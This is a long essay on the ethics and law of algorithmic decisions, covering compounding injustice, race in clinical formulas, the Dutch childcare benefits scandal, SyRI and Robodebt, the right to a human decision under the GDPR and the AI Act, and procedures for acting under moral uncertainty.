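Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an injustice. A person compounds an injustice by taking it or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and thereby making its harm worse. In Hellman's main example, Amy's partner abuses her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her an actuarially accurate price compounds this injustice by making her pay more because she was abused. An employer who rejects Aliyah because her underfunded school left her without the right skills also compounds an injustice, though less directly.

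This duty falls between a side constraint and a weight. Like a constraint, it concerns what the insurer itself does to Amy, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman accepts that it may matter only at the margins, for example for job applicants whose skills are slightly below their competitors'.

Insurers can sometimes avoid compounding an injustice at little cost to other customers. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 one-year policies of $100,000 each. Of the customers, 980 have a 0.2% chance of dying within the year, and 20 are victims of abuse with a 0.6% chance. Prices based on each group's risk would be $200 and $600, while a single price of $208 would cover the expected claims. A competitor could still attract the 980 by charging them $200, so Hellman suggests that the law may need to bind all insurers, as it does in many American states. A parole board cannot spread the burden like this.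 If it disregards a risk that stems from an unjust childhood, one person may suffer the harm of a new crime.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the duty's appeal comes from a different but similar duty. Another difficulty is that a woman with an inherited heart condition may, through misfortune, have the same risk as Amy, and it is not obvious why she should pay $600. Hellman is open to the idea that we should avoid compounding misfortune too. But if we should, much of the argument is about sharing bad luck, and the history of injustice matters less than it first seemed.

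*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) asks instead whether an accurate procedure treats like cases alike. In its example, a lender's model gives the same poor credit score to a couple from a district where lenders once refused to do business with Black residents and to someone with no comparable disadvantage. Treating the two applications identically is fair only if that history is irrelevant. Hiding race from the model does not solve the problem, because other data can reveal it. The districts that lenders avoided now have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature correlates with race. Hiding race also makes it harder for staff to notice when other data are standing in for it.

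Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that a decision-maker should never decide how to treat someone on a score alone. The lender should consider other options, such as a different interest rate, and whether a refusal would hurt this couple more than another applicant. If it is unsure how much injustice has affected them, it should give them the benefit of the doubt while it finds out more. Critics might say that this would paralyse institutions, because injustice affects almost every decision. They reply that injustice on a massive scale is worse than inefficiency, and that cautious institutions can still act provisionally.

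That answer is more convincing for some decisions than for others. If the score is accurate, the couple are more likely to default, and could lose their home if they do. A lower interest rate might make the loan safer for them, but approving it on ordinary terms would not. In an intensive care unit, waiting for more information is itself a decision about who gets treated.

### Race in clinical formulas

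Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, older formulas raised the estimate by about 16% to 18% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, and American patients can start earning waiting time for a transplant once theirs falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was therefore given about 21 and earned no waiting time, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result qualified.

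The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets American transplant rules, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function in July 2022. The ban alone would have left a clear case of compounding, because the queue would still have ranked Black patients by waiting time that the old formula had cut short. The network therefore began backdating their waiting time in January 2023, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. Hospitals must document that a patient's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it.

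Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in March 2026. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025, a median of 1.7 years each, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that 7,484 of the candidates given extra time received a kidney during the study period, and that the transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly.

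The last finding does not rule out that some patients lost out. Moving one person up a queue moves someone else down, and the overall transplant rate was rising anyway, which could have hidden a loss. About 31% of the candidates were Black, so if every extra transplant would otherwise have gone to another patient, the other patients' rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which would be easy to miss. Such a loss would not make the policy wrong, since those patients had been ahead partly because of the old formula.

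Requiring documents also excluded many people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 39.8% of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received extra time, while 38.1% lacked the required laboratory records.

Race played a different part in advice about childbirth. A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth. From 2007, American doctors widely used a calculator that estimated her chance of success from her age, body mass index, obstetric history and race or ethnicity. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* explains that the calculator gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates. According to *Automating Racism*, women who attempted a vaginal birth with an estimate below 60% had twice the complications of similar women who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor who used 60% as a cut-off would therefore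 give different advice to two women who differed only in race and had estimates of 65% and 55%.

The lower estimates may have been misleading even if they matched past results. If staff gave up on labour sooner when the patient was Black, fewer of those attempts would succeed, and the calculator would treat the effect of the staff's decisions as a fact about the patient. Its estimates would also discourage later patients from trying, leaving fewer births that could reveal the error.

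The developers have since removed race from the calculator. There is little evidence on the effects, and *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment*, which describes a survey of clinicians in New York, still calls for research on how the calculator affects counselling and outcomes. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* (2025) gives some indirect evidence. Black and Latinx patients had higher rates of severe complications with planned caesareans than with vaginal births, whereas the rates were similar for white patients. Discouraging a Black woman from attempting a vaginal birth may therefore do particular harm. But a fair comparison would have to include attempts that end in an unplanned caesarean, and Black patients who had one had the highest estimated rate of severe complications of any group.

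### The case for keeping race in

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that doctors should use any information that changes the probability of illness, including race. In their model, patients of every race benefit when doctors do so. For example, suppose the treatment threshold is 10%, as before, with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1. 100 Black patients have a 14% risk, and 100 white patients with otherwise identical records have a 4% risk. A formula without race gives everyone a 9% risk, so nobody is treated. If the formula includes race, doctors treat the Black patients, who gain 14 × 9 − 86 = 40 units in total, and the white patients still go untreated. In this example, leaving race out harms only the Black patients, whom it was meant to protect.

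The argument holds whatever caused the difference in risk. Even if racism caused the Black patients' higher risk, they still need the treatment. Hellman's duty gives no reason to withhold it, because using the prediction reduces the harm of the earlier injustice instead of adding to it.

The example assumes that patients are not competing with one another. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes predictions that help people choose their own treatment, such as whether to take a statin, from predictions used to decide who gets bail, a loan or an organ, where everyone wants to be at the same end of the scale. The case for using race is much stronger for the statin. Doctors use a kidney formula to choose treatment, and transplant programmes use it to determine priority, so it belongs to both categories.

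Using race and ethnicity to predict risk may bring only a small benefit, even for a patient's own treatment. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race and ethnicity made risk predictions substantially more accurate but improved clinical decisions only modestly. This is because a better estimate can change the recommendation only for patients whose risk is close to the screening threshold, and for them screening and not screening are nearly equally good.

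Critics quoted by The EDU Ledger object that medical formulas that use race make it seem biologically real, and so encourage its use elsewhere. A utilitarian could count that as a harm, but it would be hard to measure. Manski and Mullahy see race as a temporary substitute that doctors can drop once they can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. That seems the right aim, but removing race before the better measures exist could leave the 14% group untreated.

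### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. *Computer says no* (2025), a summary by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the algorithm took account of nationality and socioeconomic status and wrongly flagged tens of thousands of families. The authority approved low-risk claims automatically, while flagged families faced intense scrutiny and debt. It billed one mother, Chermaine Leysner, the equivalent of £84,165.

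In the scandal, unlike in the medical cases, the score determined whom officials investigated, and investigations can produce data that later seem to confirm the score. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 5% of claims in each group contain an error. Officials check 400 families in the first group and find 20 errors, then check 100 in the second and find 5. Someone comparing only the totals could conclude that the first group is four times as prone to error. Checking a random sample of families from both groups would reveal the mistake.

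Suppose instead that a random sample showed more errors among foreign nationals, perhaps because the forms were only in Dutch. The pattern would be accurate, but flagging people for their nationality would still penalise them for something other than their own conduct, which the requirement of individual consideration rules out. Translating the forms would be a better response.

### Four remedies

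Changing the label is the best remedy when a better label exists. In the health programme, this identified more of the patients the programme was meant to help. It would not help Amy, whose risk is real, and it is hard to do when predicting crime.

Changing the threshold can help a disadvantaged group immediately, but it treats people with equal risks differently and is a crude way to repair injustice. A more lenient threshold for all Black defendants would help a wealthy Black defendant but not a poor white defendant from an equally neglected school. American courts also review explicit racial classifications strictly. The kidney policy is more precise because it restores waiting time only to patients whose delay under the old formula is documented, but this also meant that patients without records got nothing.

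Changing what officials do with a score can reduce the harm of every false positive. If officials had phoned flagged Dutch families to ask for missing receipts, unequal error rates would still have been unfair, but far less damaging. Courts could likewise respond to a high score with supervision or social services instead of jail. There is some evidence that scores can support leniency. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool, and their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released. This remedy is limited when the resource is scarce, because a hospital cannot make it harmless to refuse a patient a kidney.

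The remaining option is to change the conditions that make the prediction true. If Aliyah's school had been properly funded, an employer could hire on skill without compounding an earlier injustice. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also becomes less severe as base rates converge. But changing these conditions is slow, and the institution using the score usually does not control schools or housing. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the gains from the kidney policy had flattened out because it had now made up for the past harm. Financial and social barriers that a better formula would not remove still keep many patients off the transplant list.

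## Whether people are owed a human decision

If officials had phoned the flagged Dutch families before billing them, a person would have considered each case after the algorithm classified it. Many people think institutions owe everyone something like this when making important decisions about them, even if the algorithm is accurate and its objective is fair.

People are involved in every automated decision, because they choose the objective, the data and the threshold. The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq therefore concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the right concerns when people are involved rather than whether they are. The claimant wants a person who can change the result to judge their individual case after the system has classified them. That could happen before the decision takes effect or later, on request.

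Huq (2020) limits the question to decisions that institutions make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict well. These include welfare claims, hiring and bail, but not most trials.

### Six grounds for the right

One argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when someone looked into the result. But human judgement can also make things worse. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to local pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes. A far smaller share of the pipes that people then picked were defective. Huq argues that accuracy supports human decisions only where humans are more accurate, and that in high-volume work they often are not.

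Another argument for a human decision is that it protects people's dignity. Huq answers that a hearing before a busy official can be humiliating, since a powerful stranger examines your failings, ranks you in a few minutes and may dislike you. An impersonal machine may spare people this. That is a good reply about status dignity, but in the experiments described earlier, people rated decisions by an AI as more dehumanising than the same decisions by a human. Huq expects that feeling to fade, because what seems insensitive today will seem ordinary to our children. That may happen, but an agency has to deal with people who are alive now. Huq's reply also mostly doesn't address intrinsic dignity. If an authority must let people defend themselves, it matters whether anyone or anything can respond to what they say.

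People also want an explanation. Huq points out that officials make many serious decisions without giving reasons, such as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. These examples show that reasons are not always required, but they don't show that an agency may cut off someone's benefits without giving any. Still, explanation is a weak ground for requiring a *human* decision. Huq doubts that machines are harder to understand than human minds. An official who cannot understand a score cannot explain it either, and a simple points system can show how it reached a result without an official.

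Individual treatment is no better as a general ground for a right to a human decision, and Huq rejects it too. People also generalise, as formulas do. Their ability to notice an exceptional fact that a formula misses, such as a broken leg, supports human decisions only on grounds of accuracy.

Mercy is different because it can mean departing from a correct result. An official might cancel a penalty for a man who missed an appointment while his wife was dying, even though the rules made no exception. Huq does not list mercy as a separate ground, but the reply about dignity applies to it. An official free to spare one person out of sympathy is also free to be harsh to another out of dislike. An agency could reduce that danger by letting officials soften decisions but not make them harsher. The people officials find sympathetic would still do best, so the agency would help some claimants but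 treat similar cases differently.

The last ground is accountability, the wish to have somebody who must answer for the decision. Huq thinks a machine's flaws may be easier to find and correct than a person's, and would let people enforce in court a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". This seems right about patterns of error, which an auditor can find by running thousands of test cases through a program. But a court can enforce the right only if somebody outside the agency can examine the system. Having a clerk sign each output does not provide that access, and the clerk may get the blame for a designer's mistake.

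### The better-decision argument

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Their position, which one can call the better-decision argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. When an institution decides something important about people, it owes them the best decision it can reasonably provide, where "best" includes fairness, privacy and proper procedure as well as accuracy.
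2. For some kinds of decision, a machine does better than a human by that standard.
3. A human decision has no further value that the institution owes to people.
4. So for those kinds of decision, the institution does not owe people a human decision.

The evidence on statistical prediction gives the second premise some support, at least for accuracy. Huq defends the third by going through the proposed grounds for a right to a human decision and finding that none justifies it in general. This argument works only if the list is complete and the replies succeed, and the replies on mercy and on being heard are not conclusive. Even if the argument works, a ground that fails as a general justification could still support the right in some fields.

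Coglianese adds that people may come to demand machine decisions, especially where officials treat them coldly or keep them waiting for years. Coglianese cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence, because frequent traders have more disputes and would probably come back anyway.

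The first premise depends on what counts as a better decision, and someone has to decide that. An agency, like the surgeons choosing a threshold, must decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment. Coglianese accepts that machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices. Cox goes further, arguing in reply that uncertainty about morality is itself a reason for human involvement. That argument depends on how one should choose when moral theories disagree. But most of these choices come up when people design a system, so they are a clearer reason for human control at that stage than for a human decision in each case.

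Even someone who accepts all three premises may have reason to want human review. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims. Its software wrongly refuses 400 of them and makes no other mistakes, whereas officials deciding every claim themselves would make 800 mistakes. The agency keeps the software but lets people ask for a review. Of the people refused, 200 who were wrongly refused and 300 who were correctly refused ask for a review and send in new documents. If officials correct 150 of the wrongful refusals and wrongly reverse 30 of the correct ones, the total falls to 280 mistakes. If they correct the same 150 but wrongly reverse 170, the total rises to 420.

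On this argument, whether people are owed a review depends on how well the reviewers do. Huq says that when a tool is flawed, people are owed a better tool, not necessarily a human review. That is a sound way to plan future systems, but someone who has already been wrongly refused still needs the money.

### A new human right

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023), Shany argues that a right to a human decision is becoming a universal human right. Everyone would have this right, nobody could lose it, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as by officials. A French law of 1978 was the first to ban certain decisions that relied only on automated profiling. The idea then spread to EU law, China's data protection law of 2021 and an African Union treaty that came into force in 2023. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty,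 would also protect people from significant automated decisions that take no account of their views. When Shany wrote, 31 of the 38 states needed had ratified it.

This is good evidence that many governments accept some such right. It does not answer Huq, because the justifications Shany finds in these laws, including dignity, discrimination and accountability, are largely the ones Huq disputes. Shany also acknowledges that the laws differ on which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether they ban automated decisions, let people opt out or only let them appeal. In the benefits example, a ban would produce 800 mistakes, while an appeal could produce 280. A right that covers both is too vague for an agency to apply.

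Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the purposes of the European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. Adam-Prassl would replace the focus on a human "in the loop" with human involvement before, after and above it. This could mean, for instance, that claimants help choose a benefit system's objective and can contest its decisions, and that a regulator can shut it down. Huq and Adam-Prassl both doubt the general right, but Huq wants better machine decisions that courts can enforce, while Adam-Prassl wants people to have more power over how institutions use the machines. An institution could do both, and giving people that power makes better decisions more likely, since agencies have little reason to fix faults that nobody can challenge.

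### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so the law guarantees human involvement only after the decision and only for people who ask for it.

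Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to use that word to avoid the rule (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither firm would have been fully answerable, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. After this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result. But the court did not say how much independent thought by the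 lender would be enough to take a score outside Article 22.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form they can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but telling people how different data about them would have changed the result may help. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Such an explanation gives people much of what they want from a human decision-maker, and a well-designed program could provide it.

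Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to permit companies to make solely automated decisions when one of the exceptions applies. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then automate its refusals although its staff were able to read the applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators also want to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

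The member states have been more cautious. Their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the language of a right but kept the point about contracts. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that any line could still change before the two sides agree. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

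Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, and disregard or reverse that output. But the article does not give the person affected by a decision a right to have an overseer intervene in their case.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that it moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Article 14 is therefore law, but companies do not yet have to comply with it.

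### Insurance denials in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some courts and states require human involvement in particular fields. Huq cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that courts may not use a risk score as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

Several states have passed similar rules for health insurance. A Californian law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally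 and use independent medical judgement.

These laws are narrower than a right to a human decision, since they generally let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense if a wrongful denial harms patients more than a wrongful approval, and it saves doctors' time for disputed cases. But an insurer that wants to save money would still have a reason to hurry its doctors. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. Because a doctor formally made each decision, a rule that only required a human decision-maker would not have prevented this. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is aimed at this problem.

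### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, a separate system from the one in the childcare benefits scandal, to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI combined different agencies' records, such as those on people's work, debts and housing, and compared them with a risk model. Analysts at a government inspectorate then examined the possible matches and decided which people to report as worth investigating. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell people individually that they had been reported.

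In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The court did not decide whether SyRI also breached Article 22.

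A human decision would not have prevented this harm, because SyRI already involved one. The analysts could discard a bad match, but people who did not know they were in the system still could not challenge it. A more accurate model would not have been enough either while it stayed secret, because nobody outside could confirm its accuracy. The remedy was a better law that limited the data and required the government to disclose enough for others to test the model and to tell people when an agency had reported them.

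### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use prediction. From 2015, the government compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but if a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. While out of work, she correctly receives the full benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 in that fortnight. If the system averages her $26,000 over the whole year, she appears to have earned $1,000 every fortnight and been entitled to only $200. The system therefore bills her $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,200 that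 she does not owe.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for payroll records. The scheme removed most of that checking and left people to find payslips that could be several years old. When it approved a settlement in 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

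Human checking would have prevented much of this, but only if officials had been free to look for evidence. An official who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen at once that she owed nothing. But officials had sometimes used averages themselves before the scheme, and a clerk ordered to divide by 26 would have sent her the same bill.

A better model might have identified the people most likely to have been overpaid, so that officials knew whose payslips to ask for. It could not have justified the bills, because a 90% chance that someone owes money does not establish that they do, and the one in ten who owed nothing would still have had to pay.

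Following the existing law would have prevented nearly all of the harm, since it required evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight. According to a royal commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal also ruled against some of the debts. These rulings were the kind of human decision that the claimed right requires, and they helped the people who had appealed. But the government did not contest them in a higher court, and it kept sending averaged debts to everyone else until late 2019.

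## Choosing when moral theories disagree

Government lawyers could have told the officials who ran Robodebt that averaging did not fit the law. Other decisions stay uncertain even after the facts and the law have been checked. Suppose a nursing-home resident with severe dementia keeps refusing a heart drug and can no longer understand what it is for. A care-planning model recommends hiding the drug in his food, and soundly predicts that he will probably live longer and will not notice. The law permits it, and his family have left the decision to the nurse in charge, who still doesn't know whether it is right to trick him.

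The nurse is unsure whether deceiving this man would wrong him. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it would remain even if one knew all the facts. A larger trial could reduce descriptive uncertainty, which concerns facts such as how well the heart drug works, but it could not answer the nurse's question.

Moral uncertainty also differs from disagreement. If the resident's son is certain that hiding the drug is fine and his daughter is certain that it is wrong, they disagree but neither is uncertain. The nurse could be uncertain even with nobody to disagree with. *Hardwiring Hercules?*, by the law professor Cox (2026), distinguishes both problems from what engineers call the value alignment problem, a failure to tell a machine what one wants. In an example from children's television, some children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their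 playroom again, and it puts the children in the bin. They knew what they wanted but gave the wrong instruction. The nurse, however, could write flawless instructions for either course and still not know which to give.

Engineers sometimes respond to moral uncertainty by asking many people what a machine should do and combining the answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A vote may be a fair way to set the nursing home's policy, but the nurse could still wonder whether the majority was right.

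### Three procedures for one decision

Suppose the nurse has a credence of 0.7 in a welfare theory, on which only the resident's health and comfort matter, and 0.3 in a dignity theory, on which tricking him is a serious wrong. The nurse can follow the model and hide the drug, override it and stop the drug, or compromise by offering the drug openly at every meal with some coaxing, which works on most days. The scores show how good each option is according to each theory.

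| Option | Welfare theory (credence 0.7) | Dignity theory (credence 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 10 | −30 | −2 |
| Override it | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Compromise | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |

The simplest procedure is to act on the theory one thinks is most likely to be true, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The nurse would then hide the drug. On the welfare theory, this scores one point more than the compromise, but choosing it this way ignores a 30% chance of doing something seriously wrong.

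The result of this procedure also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the nurse realises that the welfare theory has three versions, which measure wellbeing differently but all favour hiding the drug, and splits the 0.7 among them as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The dignity theory, at 0.3, is now the most likely single theory, so under this procedure the nurse should stop the drug, despite being as confident as before that hiding it is best. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, published second thoughts about it in 2022.

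William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend maximising expected choiceworthiness when theories can be compared. One multiplies each theory's score for an option by one's credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness = (credence in theory 1 × its score) + (credence in theory 2 × its score) + …

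Hiding the drug scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2. The compromise scores highest, at 6.3, although neither theory ranks it first. It scores one point less than hiding the drug if the welfare theory is true, but 30 points more if the dignity theory is true. The method assigns probabilities and stakes to moral theories, as the threshold formula does to illness and health.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord instead suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Here the welfare theory has 70 delegates and the dignity theory 30. Under simple majority voting, the 70 would always win, so Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats. If they fail to agree, they face a gamble with a 70% chance of hiding the drug and a 30% chance of stopping it. This gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3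 × 6 = 8.8 to the welfare delegates and −19.5 to the dignity delegates. Both sides therefore accept the compromise, which is worth 9 to the welfare delegates and 0 to the dignity delegates.

The agreement is fragile. If the compromise scored 8.5 on the welfare theory, the 70 delegates would reject it unless the others gave way on some other decision. Because the delegates are imaginary, someone has to specify how they bargain, including which other decisions they may trade.

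### Comparing stakes across theories

The total for expected choiceworthiness depends on the number −30, and it is hard to say where that number comes from. The dignity theory may imply that tricking the resident is much worse than coaxing him, but it does not imply how many points of welfare that difference equals, because welfare is not the measure in that theory.

To see how much this matters, multiply all the dignity scores by a number k. The totals become:

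- follow the model: 7 − 9k
- override it: 4.2 + 1.5k
- compromise: 6.3

Following the model is best if k is below about 0.08, overriding it is best if k is above 1.4, and the compromise is best in between. The best option therefore depends on k, even when the nurse's credences and each theory's ranking of the options stay the same. A patient can compare numb hands with a relapse using a single set of values, but the nurse has to compare two sets of values, and neither includes the exchange rate between them.

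Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* when designing software agents that learn by trial and error. If one theory's scores are in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers will be a million times larger and dominate the total, even though the choice of units has no moral significance. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. They suggest first combining the theories that do share a scale, then using another method to settle conflicts between the rest.

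One such method gives every theory the same spread of scores. In the example, the welfare scores cover 4 points, from 6 to 10, and the dignity scores cover 35. Setting k to 4/35, or about 0.11, makes the ranges equal, and the compromise wins. (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which here gives almost the same k.) But the result depends on which options we include. Suppose we add an option that nobody would choose, stopping all the resident's medicines, which scores −100 on the welfare theory and 0 on the dignity theory. The welfare range grows to 110, k rises to about 3.1, and overriding the model now wins. Equal spreads also imply that the choice matters equally on both theories, which is often false.

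Some theories may only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. For these theories, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a voting rule, the Borda count, in which an option gets one point for each option it beats under a theory, weighted by credence in that theory. Hiding the drug gets 1.4, the compromise 1 and stopping the drug 0.6, so under this rule the nurse should follow the model. Stockholm University's *How should we make decisions when we’re uncertain about what we ought*, which introduces the book, explains that the right rule depends on the content of one's moral hypotheses. So before choosing a rule, the nurse must decide whether the dignity theory measures how wrong an option is or only ranks options.

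### Extreme theories

With the original scores, the compromise beats hiding the drug if the nurse's credence in the dignity theory exceeds about 3%. If the stakes were higher, a much smaller credence would be enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a collapsed person, and the left-hand room is home to four people who have a 50% chance of being in. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which scores going left −1 and going right −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000 because leaving someone in plain danger breaks an absolute duty. Weighted by credence, the totals are about −101 for going left and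 −12 for going right, so the robot goes right, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to this problem as a procedure can be, since a theory with very little credence can still determine the choice if its stakes are high enough.

A side constraint makes the problem worse. If the dignity theory forbids deception whatever the benefits, deception must score minus infinity under it, and any credence above zero in the theory would then be enough to rule deception out. If letting the resident go untreated scored minus infinity under another theory, the totals for hiding the drug and for stopping it would both be minus infinity.

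Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One drops the most extreme scores before averaging. The other picks the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence, and they prove that this method is not fanatical at all. But in the nurse's case the welfare theory has more than half the credence, so the median is always the welfare score, and the method recommends hiding the drug. The method protects the nurse from extreme theories, but here it does so by ignoring the stakes of a theory that has a 30% chance of being true.

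Letting an unlikely theory decide is sometimes reasonable. A surgeon who thought there was a 1% chance of having the wrong patient on the table would stop and check, because the harm would be so great. If a 1% chance of a grave moral wrong seems less worrying, that may be because we are so unsure how bad the wrong would be. The score of −10,000 was an assumption, and the robot would have gone to the left room if the score had been −100.

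### Whether credences matter at all

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the whole enterprise, arguing that what someone ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on how confident they are in various theories. A slave owner who was certain that slavery was permissible still acted wrongly, and 99% credence in a theory that allowed it would have been no excuse. Similarly, if hiding the drug is wrong, the nurse's credence of 0.7 in the welfare theory does not make it right. Weatherson adds that running a risk of acting wrongly is not itself wrong.

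Defenders can agree that credences do not change what is right. They are asking what it makes sense to do when someone wants to act rightly but does not know how. Cox draws this distinction for judges, between what a judge ought to do as a judge and what it would be rational to do while unsure of that. The nurse has to do something at the next meal, and being told to do whatever is right does not help the nurse decide.

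But the objection does limit what the procedures can achieve, because an agency cannot justify a wrong by showing that its credences were reasonable and its calculations correct. The nurse may also be unsure which procedure to use. In this example, My Favourite Theory, the Borda count and the median favour hiding the drug, while expected choiceworthiness and the parliament favour the compromise, although Cox suggests that different procedures may often agree.

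### Cox's case against building in one theory

Cox objects that the better-decision argument assumes the designers know what "better" means, or can simply pick a meaning when they don't.

Cox illustrates what is wrong with picking by imagining a program called Chief Justice Robot, which reads lawyers' briefs and issues rulings with written opinions. Its designers have to give it a jurisprudence, a complete theory of what a judge ought to do, all things considered. They are unsure which one is correct, so they install the one most likely to be. Cox had already used two cases in *The Uncertain Judge* (2023) to show why this is irrational.

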